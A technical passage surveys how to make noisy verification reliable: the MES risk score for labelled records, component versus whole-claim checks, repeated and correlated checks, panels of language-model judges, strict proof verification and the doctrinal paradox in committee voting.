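In their worked example, the conclusion is that a company called BHealthy was bought after one of its founders had graduated from the University of São Paulo. Three records support it: the purchase, the founder's role and the founder's degree. The tool labels all three "correct", with error probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Records about a second founder might also support the conclusion, but the tool has not labelled them, so they do not affect the score.

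The table gives the probability of these three labels before and after a better check reduces the error probability for the purchase from 0.3 to 0.1.

| False records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.432 |
| Degree only | 0.224 | 0.288 |
| Purchase only | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Founder's role only | 0.084 | 0.108 |

If two or three records are false, the probability is below 0.1 both before and after. The MES therefore rises from 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224 to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, even though the tool has become more reliable and its labels have not changed.

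This is because, in the worst case, the degree record is false and the purchase record is true. A more reliable label for the purchase fits both this case and the case where all three records are true better by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 2 to 3. The more reliable label also makes it much less plausible that the purchase record is false, so the evidence for the conclusion is stronger even though the MES has risen.

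Schreiber and Amsterdamer call a record "risky" if making its label more reliable can raise the MES. All three records here are risky. For example, reducing the error probability for the degree from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the MES to 0.216, but reducing it further to 0.01 raises the MES to 0.238, because the worst case is then a false purchase record.

An ordinary probability of error behaves differently here. Suppose each record has a 0.9 prior probability of being true, independently of the others, and only these three can support the conclusion. A more reliable label for the purchase then lowers the probability that the conclusion is wrong, given the labels, from 0.135 to 0.105.

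The ordinary probability can rise when a label points against the conclusion. If one founder record is labelled "correct" and another "incorrect", greater confidence in the second label reasonably removes some of the support for calling the person a founder. Before seeing the labels, someone who will use Bayes' rule cannot expect to make more errors with a better check, because they could add random mistakes to it and recover the old one. With a fixed combining rule, a better check can increase expected errors, as the perfect check of C showed.

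A low MES can also understate the risk of a false conclusion. It bounds only the probability of one exact set of labels, although Schreiber and Amsterdamer describe it as an upper bound on how likely a conclusion's label is to be wrong. Suppose all ten founder records are false and each label has an error probability of 0.1. If the tool labels one record "correct" and nine "incorrect", the MES is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039. Yet the tool had a 65% chance of labelling at least one record "correct" and so reaching the same false conclusion. Scores also tend to shrink as the number of labels grows, and Schreiber and Amsterdamer suggest an averaged version that accounts for this.

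### Choosing which labels to recheck

Schreiber and Amsterdamer's program, MESReduce, repeatedly finds the conclusion with the highest MES and selects records to recheck. It picks a single record that isn't risky if there is one. Otherwise, it picks several to recheck together, because large enough improvements to a suitable group always lower the score. If the conclusion is labelled "correct", the group is a complete set of records that supports it. If it is labelled "incorrect", the group includes at least one record labelled "incorrect" from every possible line of support.

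They tried the program on NELL, a collection of facts that software gathered from the web. The conclusions linked sports teams, sports and leagues through a shared athlete. One doubtful conclusion linked the Rangers to both baseball and the National Hockey League, and all the records behind it were risky.

| First labels from | Rechecks by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Crowd workers | 0.961 → 1.0 | 0.833 → 0.933 |
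| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Crowd workers, up to 100 votes | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.900 → 0.966 |
| Anomaly detector | Gemini 3 Pro, up to 100 calls | 0.961 → 1.0 | 0.833 → 0.833 |

Precision is the share of accepted conclusions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct conclusions that the procedure accepts. The anomaly detector judged records only by surface features such as length and word count, so there was much room for improvement. These three cases also don't show whether another way of choosing the rechecks would have done as well.

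Larger simulations compared MESReduce with simpler strategies, such as choosing records at random or choosing those with the least reliable labels. With randomly generated labels, MESReduce lowered the MES on all 16 database queries, while the simpler strategies often raised it. This test favours MESReduce because the program is designed to lower the MES.

Accuracy is a fairer test. Schreiber and Amsterdamer tracked it throughout the simulated rechecks and reported the worst of 100 runs for each strategy. When every label was wrong at the start, MESReduce did best on 12 of 14 queries. With randomly generated labels, it did best on eight, tied with all the others at zero on two, and lost to a simpler strategy on four. Some of the strategies that beat it just chose the records that appeared most often in the formulas. Using the formula's structure seems to help, but there is weaker evidence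 that the MES is the best way to use it.

### Checking components instead of whole candidates

Checking the parts of a claim separately can also shorten the search for the correct one. Suppose a medical report answers six yes-or-no questions about a scan, with one candidate report for each of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of answers. A reader who can check each answer separately can find the correct report in six checks, while one who can only check whether a whole report is correct may have to go through nearly all 64.

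Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, prove this for any number of components, M. With K = 2ᴹ candidates, M component checks always find the correct one. After q checks of whole candidates and a final guess, the probability of success is at most

q/K + [(K − q)/K] × [1/(K − q)] = (q + 1)/K.

The first term is the chance that one of the q checks finds the correct candidate. The second is the chance that the checks miss it and the guess picks it. With 64 candidates, six whole-candidate checks succeed 11% of the time, and a success rate above 95% takes 60 checks. With 20 components, the comparison is between 20 component checks and about 996,000 whole-candidate checks.

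The proof assumes that the candidates include every combination exactly once, that all are equally likely to be correct, that each component can be checked separately, and that the checks are never wrong. If each check is instead right with probability ρ, independently of the others, all M are right with probability ρᴹ. The checker in the running example is right about a component 92.5% of the time on average when true and false are equally likely. With six components, it therefore finds the correct report among the 64 candidates with probability 0.925⁶ = 0.63. With 20 components, the probability falls to 0.21.

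Noise reduces accuracy even more when whole candidates are checked. If the checker from the running example checks all 64 reports, it wrongly passes about six of the 63 incorrect ones. Choosing at random from the reports that pass gives the correct one only 15% of the time. Component checking takes fewer checks and is more reliable here, if the checker's error rates are the same for components and whole reports.

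The gains were much smaller in practice. Zhang, Fang and colleagues tested a method based on this idea on questions about medical images, using 16 model-generated candidate answers per question. On four datasets, the method was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, and on two of these the difference could easily have been due to chance. The candidates did not include every combination of components. On one dataset, 706 of the 1,333 questions that the majority vote got wrong had no correct candidate.

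The model's component checks also did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means a check is no help in choosing an answer, while checks of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. A wrong answer can contain true components, so even an accurate component check may be little help in choosing an answer.

### When one verdict replaces many checks

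Inferring some verdicts from others also saves checks. If ten catalogue entries all refer to the chemist, comparing every pair takes 45 checks. Comparing one entry with each of the others takes only nine, and the other 36 verdicts follow because two entries that match a third also match each other. But one wrong "different" verdict then separates an entry from all nine others, which makes nine pairs wrong.

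Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, calculate the increase in wrong pairs for checkers with a small error rate. For ten entries, comparing one with all the others produces about 1.8 times as many wrong pairs as checking all 45 pairs separately. Comparing the entries in a chain, each with the next, produces about 3.7 times as many, because an error in the middle of the chain separates five entries from the other five. Comparing one entry with all the others keeps the factor below 2 for any number of entries, and no other order gives a lower factor. With a random order, the factor grows roughly as the cube root of the number of entries.

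Simple implications such as "if A then B" carry no such penalty, on average, if the checker takes the claims in random order. Suppose a wrong verdict on one claim would corrupt k claims, including that one. It does so only if the checker reaches that claim before the other k − 1, because an earlier correct verdict on any of them would imply the right verdict on it. The probability of reaching it first is 1/k, so the error produces one wrong claim on average, the same as without any inference.

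"And" upsets this balance because, in "if A and B then C", it takes correct verdicts on both B and C to reveal that A is false. Suppose 100 such rules share a false premise A, while each has its own true B and false C. If the checker errs only on A, Gui and Shen's formula gives an average of 8.9 wrong claims, and this average grows roughly as the square root of the number of rules.

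## Repeating checks, and errors that repeats share

The simplest remedy for a checker that errs is to run it again. If it checks every part three times, we need a rule for when the verdicts on a part differ. We can follow the majority, reject the part if any check objects, or accept it if any check approves. If the mistakes are independent, the checker in the running example has these error rates on a single part.

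| Rule for three checks | True part rejected | False part accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Majority | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Reject if any check objects | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| Accept if any check approves | 0.0001 | 0.271 |

The last two rules apply the AND and OR rules to repeats of one check, and each lowers one error rate but raises the other. Taking the majority result lowers both, as it does whenever both rates start below one half and the mistakes are independent.

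The next table gives the probability of accepting a 20-part claim when each rule is applied to every part and the 20 results are joined with "and" or "or". Taking votes on the verdict for the whole claim would give different numbers.

| Rule for three checks | "And", all true | "And", one false | "Or", none true | "Or", one true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 0.36 | 0.038 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
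| Majority | 0.86 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.996 |
| Reject if any check objects | 0.046 | 0.00005 | 0.020 | 0.86 |
| Accept if any check approves | 0.998 | 0.27 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The main risk for a true "and" claim is false rejection. Requiring three approvals for every part makes this much more likely, because the checker must approve 60 times in a row. Accepting a part after at least one approval accepts almost every true claim, but also 27% of the claims with one false part. For "or" claims, the main risk is false acceptance, so requiring three approvals for a part is useful. It lowers the acceptance rate for wholly false claims from 88% to 2%, but it also rejects 14% of the claims with one true part.

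Requiring unanimous approval also magnifies technical faults. *Viva La Vida* (2026), on teams of AI agents that search for proofs, traces a failure of its verifier to a unanimity rule combined with software that counted errors in the checking process as rejections. If each check crashes 2% of the time and a proof needs 12 approvals, crashes alone would reject 22% of sound proofs.

### How many checks a long claim needs

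In 1994, Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal studied how many checks it takes to evaluate an "or" when each check gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability p, for true and false parts alike. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, found the leading term of the answer. To reach the right verdict on n parts with an error probability of at most δ, the best procedure needs on average about

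n ln(1/δ) / D

checks, where

D = (1 − 2p) ln[(1 − p)/p].

The same number holds for "and", by De Morgan's laws. D measures how informative one check is. With p = 0.10, an approval multiplies the odds that a part is true by 9, and a rejection divides them by 9. Each check therefore moves the log odds by ln 9 = 2.20, in the right direction 90% of the time and the wrong direction otherwise. D is the average movement in the right direction, 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats (units of natural logarithm). For δ = 0.01, the leading term is 4.61/1.76, or about 2.6 checks per part.

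The number of checks per part does not grow with n, even though a longer "and" offers more opportunities for a false rejection, because passing a part and rejecting it require different levels of confidence. A false claim has at least one false part, and the procedure needs to catch only one, so it can pass each part with ordinary confidence. But wrongly rejecting any of the n parts would make the procedure reject a true claim, so rejecting a part requires confidence that grows with n. True parts rarely come close to rejection, so the extra checks are seldom necessary.

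Under a simple scoring rule, each part of a claim starts at 0, gains a point for every approval and loses one for every rejection. A part passes at +3, and if any part falls to −L, the procedure rejects the whole claim. If each check has a 10% chance of being wrong, a false part reaches +3 first about once in 9³ = 729 attempts, and a true part reaches −L first about once in 9ᴸ. A claim with more parts needs a larger L, but a true part still passes after about 3/0.8 = 3.75 checks whatever L is, because it gains 0.8 points per check on average.

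The table gives the smallest L that keeps the risk of rejecting a true claim below 1%. For comparison, the last column shows how many checks per part a majority vote would need if every part received the same fixed number.

| Parts | Score for rejection | Average checks of a true part | Average checks of a false part | Checks per part by fixed majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | 3.75 | 5 | 11 |
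| 1,000 | −6 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | −9 | 3.75 | 11 | 31 |

The average of 3.75 checks equals ln 729 divided by 1.76, as the formula gives for δ = 1/729. The average is above 2.6 because scores move in whole points. A pass mark of +2 would take only 2.5 checks on average, but a false part would pass once in 81 attempts, slightly more often than the 1% target allows.

Zhu and colleagues use a two-stage procedure. For an "or", the first stage checks each part repeatedly until its verdict on that part is correct with probability 1 − δ, then collects the parts that appear true. The procedure rejects the claim if it collects no parts, and accepts it if it collects far more than chance mistakes would produce. Otherwise, the second stage checks the collected parts again in a knockout tournament. When 1,000 parts are all false and δ = 0.01, the first stage collects about ten or fewer, so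 the second stage adds little to the total number of checks.

They also prove that no procedure can do much better. For an "and", their argument compares a wholly true claim with one in which a single part is false. Only checks of that part can tell the two apart, and since it could be any of the n parts, all of them need attention. With m checks in total, the error probability in the worst case is at least

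¼ exp(−mD/n).

With 10% noise, one check per part therefore leaves a risk of at least 4.3%, however the procedure combines the verdicts. By the bound, reducing the risk to 1% takes at least 1.8 checks per part. The estimate of 2.6 becomes accurate only when δ is very small.

The running checker's error rates are unequal, so its checks are more informative about false parts than about true ones. The average movement per check is 1.99 nats for a true part and 2.38 for a false one. The leading term is therefore about 2.3 checks per part for a long "and", where most checks go to true parts, and about 1.9 for a long "or", where most go to false ones.

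These savings depend on choosing what to check next based on earlier verdicts. A companion paper, *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), shows that fixing all the checks in advance requires the number per part to grow with the logarithm of n. The last column of the table follows this pattern.

### Claims about how many parts are true

A claim such as "at least k of the n parts are true" usually takes more checks than an "and" or "or" claim. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) show in *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* that about n ln(m/δ)/D checks are enough, where m is the smaller of k and n − k + 1. For "and" and "or", m is 1, which gives 2.6 checks per part. For "at least 999 of 1,000", which allows one failure, m is 2 and the number rises to 3.0 checks per part. For "more than half of 1,000", m is 500 and the number is 6.2.

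Such a claim needs extra checking because its truth can depend on a single part when hundreds of others are true and hundreds are false. Wrongly passing any false part or wrongly rejecting any true one can then change the result. Both verdicts are common, and both need high confidence.

The number of checks that Wang and colleagues prove sufficient is at most twice their lower bound. In one of their examples, the 1994 bounds had left a gap of more than 8,000. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) determines the number for these threshold claims exactly, apart from lower-order terms. It also proves that the number of checks per part must grow with the logarithm of n for any formula whose total influence, the sum of every part's probability of being decisive, is proportional to n. "An even number of the parts are true" is the extreme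 case, since every part is always decisive.

### A floor that repetition cannot lower

All these numbers depend on the checker's errors being independent from one check to the next. But a language model that accepts a false date because its training data repeated the same error will probably accept it again. Repeating the check does not remove this kind of shared error.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula for this. Suppose that a share c of false parts lies in a blind spot, where every check misses them, and that a check catches any other false part with probability s, independently of the other checks. If one objection is enough for rejection, the probability that a false part survives m checks is

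c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ.

Each repeat shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Setting c = 0.04 and s = 0.9375 matches the running example, where the checker has a rate of 0.10 on a single check.

| Checks | False part accepted, independent mistakes | False part accepted, 4% blind spot | True part rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.14 |
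| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.040 | 0.23 |

After the second check, further repeats do little except add false rejections. Three approvals out of three are also much weaker evidence than they seem. With the blind spot, they multiply the odds that a part is true by only 21, compared with 857 if the mistakes were independent.

The checker can also have blind spots on true parts. If it always rejects 2% of them, perhaps because it mistakes an unstated convention for a gap, even the most lenient rule for combining repeated checks passes at most 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of true 20-part claims.

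Gutiérrez concludes that reaching a target below the floor requires new sources of evidence, such as other tools, human expertise or formal checks. A second checker that also misses 4% of false parts, but independently of the first, would lower the floor to 0.16%.

Taking a majority vote over repeated checks can increase error. Suppose a checker never accepts seven of eight false parts but accepts the eighth 80% of the time. Its average false-acceptance rate is 0.10. A majority of three checks accepts the eighth part 90% of the time, which raises the average to 0.112, and more repeats push it towards 0.125. If mistakes were independent across repeats, a majority of three would lower the average to 0.028.

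Iyengar measured this effect with answers to questions from two benchmarks, treating a call to one of eight language models, chosen at random, as a single check. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, replacing one check with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance became slightly weaker evidence of correctness because the rate for wrong answers rose by a larger proportion. Iyengar proves that, when the proposer can draw unlimited candidates, repeated checks lower the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On the science questions of GPQA, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%, so the vote clearly helped there. On MATH-500,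 the attainable share of correct answers hardly changed on average, but nine checks lowered it for 61% of the problems.

### How much a panel of models is worth

Using several models instead of repeating one should reduce shared errors, but experiments suggest that it does so only in part. A common summary is the effective number of judges. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then the average of their votes varies as much as that of

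k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The effective number describes the spread of the votes, but the risk that all the judges are wrong together has to be measured directly. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine were right on another 29%, also far more than expected under independence. In half of the mistakes shared by all nine, the models reported a contradiction where there was none.

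*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Its researchers had predicted that errors would correlate more strongly within a model family or prompt style than across them, but neither factor generally explained the shared errors. On one dataset, models from the same family made more similar mistakes, but the ten models were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges. Two models that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Choosing different models therefore helps somewhat, but an organisation that adds a tenth model to its panel can't count on getting a tenth independent opinion.

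### Mistakes that go together on different parts

When checks cover different parts of a claim instead of repeating the same check, correlated errors make a true "and" claim more likely to pass, because errors that occur together lead to fewer wrong rejections.

Suppose that the checker is lenient with half of the biographies and never rejects a true fact in them, but is strict with the other half and rejects 10% of true facts. Its average false-rejection rate is still 0.05. A true 20-fact biography now passes with probability

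0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.56,

compared with 0.36 if the mistakes are independent. Any such variation between biographies has this effect, because the biographies that gain from leniency gain more than the others lose from strictness.

False claims may also pass more often. If the checker accepts 20% of false facts when it is lenient and none when it is strict, its average false-acceptance rate is still 10%. But a biography with one false fact now passes 10% of the time, the most that the AND rule allows, instead of 3.8%, because the lenient checker no longer wrongly rejects any of the true facts. A wholly true biography is now only 5.6 times as likely to pass as one with a single false fact, down from 9.5 times.

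For "or", the same kind of correlation makes a false claim less likely to pass. If the false-acceptance rate is 0 half the time and 0.20 the other half, a claim with 20 false parts passes 49% of the time, compared with 88% at a constant rate of 0.10.

Positive correlation also reduces the main drawback of requiring every repeat to approve, which is that each added repeat can reject more true parts. If the repeats always object to the same few true parts, adding more of them rejects hardly any others. Requiring every repeat to approve therefore works best when the checks wrongly reject the same true parts but miss different errors.

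### Pessimistic verification of proofs

The strict rule is promising for language models that check mathematical proofs, because they tend to overlook errors much more often than they invent them. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of the rule, all of which reject a proof as soon as one check reports a critical error.

The simple form has a model check the whole proof several times. The vertical form cuts the proof into blocks of a few lines and has the model check each block once, with the full proof as context. The progressive form combines the two by checking the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter. It stops when it finds an error, so obvious errors take few checks to find. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

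The main tests used olympiad solutions that human experts had graded, and only those with full marks counted as correct. GPT-5-mini gave these results on 1,000 solutions.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 92% | about 66% |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85% | 82% |

The 66% figure follows from the reported "balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the two success rates. Of the two error rates, r rose from 0.08 to 0.15 and a fell from 0.34 to 0.18. A correct proof had been 2.7 times as likely to be accepted as a flawed one, and it became 4.6 times as likely.

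Majority voting had almost no effect, however many checks Huang and colleagues ran. They explain that any one check is often unlikely to notice an error, so the few that do are outvoted. The strict rule needs only one check to notice it. This fits the example of the deceptive part, since majority voting can't catch a flawed proof that usually gets past the checker.

The results also suggest that the checks shared many of their false alarms. On a subset of 300 solutions, one check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs. If twelve such checks erred independently, all of them would approve a correct proof only 38% of the time. But twelve strict checks had a balanced F1 of 0.87, which requires that at least 77% of the correct proofs passed. The same score is consistent with the checks missing anywhere from 0% to 23% of the flawed proofs, whereas independent checks would have missed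 practically none.

The progressive form scored almost as well, at 0.85, with a fifth of the computation. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score rose from 0.52 with one check to 0.77 with twelve checks, and to 0.79 with the progressive form.

Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human experts had marked correct but the progressive form had rejected. Some of these apparent false alarms were correct rejections, because the proofs contained errors that the experts had missed.

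| Model | Proofs reviewed | No real error | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, half of its rejections of proofs graded correct were justified, and its false-rejection rate was nearer 0.08 than 0.15. The strict rule would then have wrongly rejected far fewer proofs than it appeared to under the original grades. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were unfounded, so with that model the rule did reject correct proofs. These samples are small, and the researchers were judging their own method. They also concentrated on the rejected proofs, although the graders may have missed errors in accepted ones too.

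Huang and colleagues also used the checks to guide revisions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them in response to the objections. By the researchers' own grading, its score rose from 13 of 42 points without checks to 17 with twelve strict checks per round and 22 with the progressive form. Most of the gain came from one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 7. On another problem, it fell from 6 to 4. Six problems are too few to show how large the benefit usually is.

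### Repeated checks of rewritten proofs

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* combines the strict rule with checking a proof module by module. A language model first rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language. The model then checks each module, assuming that the earlier results used in that module are correct. Another call to a model, the calibrator, reviews the objections and decides which ones matter. The whole process can run several times, and one run that finds an error is enough to reject the proof.

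The hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. Recall was the share of these errors that the method found, and precision was the share of its objections that matched one of them. With a single run, checking the rewritten proofs gave a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 when the same model, GPT-5.5, checked the original text. The difference in recall is about three errors.

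Repeating the check hardly improved recall on the original text, and raised recall on the rewritten proofs only from 0.66 to 0.71. If the runs had missed errors independently, two runs would have reached 0.88. To save money, all the runs in this test used the same rewritten version, so any flaw that the rewriting had hidden stayed hidden in every run. This may partly explain the small gain.

On the 200 competition solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, eight runs of either method found about 90% of the wrong steps, but checking the rewritten proofs produced 28% fewer false objections per solution. The calibrator was essential. When the researchers had it treat every objection to a module as valid, the method did worse than direct checks of the original. Separate checks of the original steps, each with the full solution as context, could not replace the rewriting. They produced fewer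 false objections but needed six repeats, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as a single direct check.

A third test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini found more of these errors in the rewritten proofs than in the originals, and raised fewer objections that matched none of the corrections. About 40% of the errors were still not found in any of the eight runs. Both methods also raised several unmatched objections per paper. Some of these may have identified real errors that the authors had not noticed or mentioned, so the precision on this test is a lower limit.

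## When splitting a claim makes the verdict more or less reliable

A checker can judge a whole biography at once, or judge its parts separately and combine the verdicts. Which method is more reliable depends on how much easier the parts are to judge and on which kind of error matters more.

### Break-even conditions

Let R and A be the one-shot check's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates for the whole claim, and let r and a be the rates for a single part. If the errors are independent, splitting an "and" claim with n parts lowers the false-rejection rate when 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ is below R, which means

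r < 1 − ⁿ√(1 − R).

For small R, this limit is roughly R/n. If the one-shot check wrongly rejects 20% of true 20-part claims, checking the parts separately does better only if each check wrongly rejects less than about 1.1% of true parts.

| Parts | Limit on r if R = 5% | Limit on r if R = 20% | Limit on r if R = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 10.6% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
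| 100 | 0.05% | 0.22% | 0.69% |

The condition for false acceptance is much easier to meet. A claim with one false part is the hardest kind to catch, and splitting lowers its chance of passing when

a(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ < A.

Splitting an "and" claim lets through fewer false claims if a, the rate at which the part check accepts false parts, is below A, the rate at which the one-shot check accepts false claims. This holds for any number of parts. A somewhat higher a also works, because wrongly rejecting a true part can stop a false claim. For an "or" claim, the stricter limit is on a rather than on r, the rate at which the part check rejects true parts. If the one-shot check wrongly accepts 20% of false 20-part "or" claims, a must be below 1.1% for splitting to let through fewer of them. To reject fewer true claims, r only has to be below R, the rate at which the one-shot check rejects them.

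### Stricter or better

Suppose the checker in the running example is as accurate on a whole 20-fact biography as on a single fact, so that R = 0.05 and A = 0.10. Splitting the biography then raises the false-rejection rate from 5% to 64%, and lowers the false-acceptance rate for a biography with one false fact from 10% to 3.8%. An editor could get the same result much more simply by running the one-shot check and throwing away 62% of its acceptances at random.

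The two procedures match because a biography with no errors or one error has at least 19 true facts out of 20, and the split check passes those 19 with the same probability, 0.95¹⁹ = 0.38. If flawless biographies and those with one error are equally common, splitting loses 9.5 correct acceptances for every wrong acceptance it prevents. With two or more false facts, the split check does better than random discarding because it has more than one chance to catch an error.

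A one-shot checker can usually become stricter more effectively by raising its cut-off score than by discarding verdicts at random. Suppose it scores each biography, and the scores of true and false biographies follow bell curves of equal width. If it raised its cut-off until it rejected 64% of the true biographies, its false-acceptance rate would fall to about 0.05%, compared with 3.8% for the split check.

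Evaluators should compare the split and one-shot checks at the same false-rejection rate to see which accepts fewer false claims. If they can't adjust the one-shot check, they should at least require the split check to have a higher ratio of true to false acceptances. Randomly discarding some of the claims the one-shot check accepts would also make it stricter, but on average would leave that ratio unchanged.

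Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *When Verification Fails*. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash judge scientific claims against evidence. A lenient prompt told it to accept a claim unless the evidence contradicted it, and a strict one told it to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part. They tried each prompt with and without an instruction to list the claim's parts first. They then plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. Varying a checker's strictness traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve on this kind of plot.

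Listing the parts made the lenient prompt more lenient and the strict prompt stricter, but all the results lay along a single curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed the better checker, but it lay on that curve too. It rejected 83% of the hardest false claims about charts, compared with Gemini's 61%, but accepted only 53% of the true ones, compared with Gemini's 76%. In this test the model listed and judged the parts within one answer, so checking each part separately might still help.

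### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Splitting a claim usually changes two things at once, since the parts may be easier to judge and the verdicts are combined differently. A problem from voting theory isolates the effect of combining verdicts. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) considers a committee that must decide a question with several parts. In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the article, the example is a candidate who deserves tenure only if both the teaching and the research are good enough.

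The committee can take a majority vote on each part and grant tenure if both votes pass, which is the premise-based procedure. Or each member can apply the AND rule privately and vote on tenure itself, which is the conclusion-based procedure. Every member judges both parts with the same accuracy under either procedure. The procedures differ only in whether the committee combines the members' opinions before or after combining the parts.

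Suppose three judges independently assess a two-part claim joined by "and", and each is right about each part 70% of the time. A majority is right about a given part with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so if the judges vote on each part separately, they accept a true claim with probability 0.784² = 0.61. If they vote on the whole claim instead, each judge accepts a true claim with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and a majority accepts it with probability 0.485.

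| True parts | Accepted by voting on each part | Accepted by voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Voting on each part is therefore the more lenient procedure here. With three judges, the two procedures give different verdicts only when one judge accepts both parts, another accepts only the teaching and the third accepts only the research. Each part then passes by two votes to one, but two of the three judges reject the whole. Legal scholars call such a conflict the doctrinal paradox. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) cites a 1990 referendum in California in which fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen the winning combination of results on three environmental proposals.

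Should the committee accept the claim when this happens? Let π be the probability that each part is true before the vote, independently of the other, and let p be each judge's chance of being right. One vote for a part cancels the vote against it, so the odds that the part is true are

[π/(1 − π)] × [p/(1 − p)].

Accepting is more likely right than wrong if the probability that both parts are true is above one half. That requires each part to have a probability above √0.5 = 0.707, or odds above about 2.41. With p = 0.7, voting on each part therefore gives more correct verdicts than voting on the whole if π is above 0.51, and fewer if π is lower. This threshold rises to 0.62 with less competent judges (p = 0.6) and falls to 0.21 at p = 0.9.

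Bovens and Rabinowicz find the same pattern in larger committees. Voting on each part is usually more reliable, but voting on the whole can do better when the committee is small, its members are not very competent and the parts are unlikely to be true. A judge who mistakes a candidate's poor teaching for good and good research for poor still correctly votes against tenure. Such lucky mistakes matter most when few candidates deserve tenure.

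If the committee must also be right about the reasons, voting on each part is always better. In the example, the majority vote is right on both parts with probability 0.61, whichever parts are true. The probability that most judges are individually right about both parts is only 0.49.

### Larger committees

More judges make the difference much larger. A judge accepts a true two-part claim with probability p², and a large committee that votes on the whole will almost certainly reject it if p² is below one half. List proves that the dividing line is again p = 0.707. With 101 judges who are each right about each part 65% of the time, voting on each part accepts a true claim more than 99% of the time, while voting on the whole accepts it about 6% of the time. When the claim is false, both procedures reach the right verdict as the committee grows, but voting on the whole needs fewer judges to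 do so.

Voting on the overall verdict helps only if the checker's accuracy on each of the k parts is above the kth root of one half, which is 0.966 for 20 parts. The checker in the running example accepts 95% of true facts, so it falls just short. Taking the majority of three independent checks on each fact accepts a flawless 20-fact biography 86% of the time, but taking the majority of three overall verdicts, each reached with the AND rule, accepts it only 29% of the time. Adding more votes on the overall verdict would lower that 29% further.

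These results depend on each judge's mistakes on different parts being independent. List notes that if a judge who is right about one part is always right about the others, the two procedures always agree and the extra requirement disappears.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately, using a claim with one false part as the worst case. They prove that, for two-part claims, voting on each part always gives a larger gap between the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates than voting on the whole. But with 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, voting on the whole is better if a false acceptance does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false rejection. This threshold rises to about 11 times if the judges are right 75% of the time, and about 64 times if they are right 90% of the time.

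Much of this advantage comes from extra strictness, which a committee can also get by requiring more than a simple majority on each part. The table gives results for 11 judges who are each right 70% of the time.

| Procedure | True claim accepted | Claim with one false part accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 votes for each part | 0.85 | 0.072 |
| At least 7 votes for each part | 0.62 | 0.017 |
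| At least 8 votes for each part | 0.32 | 0.002 |
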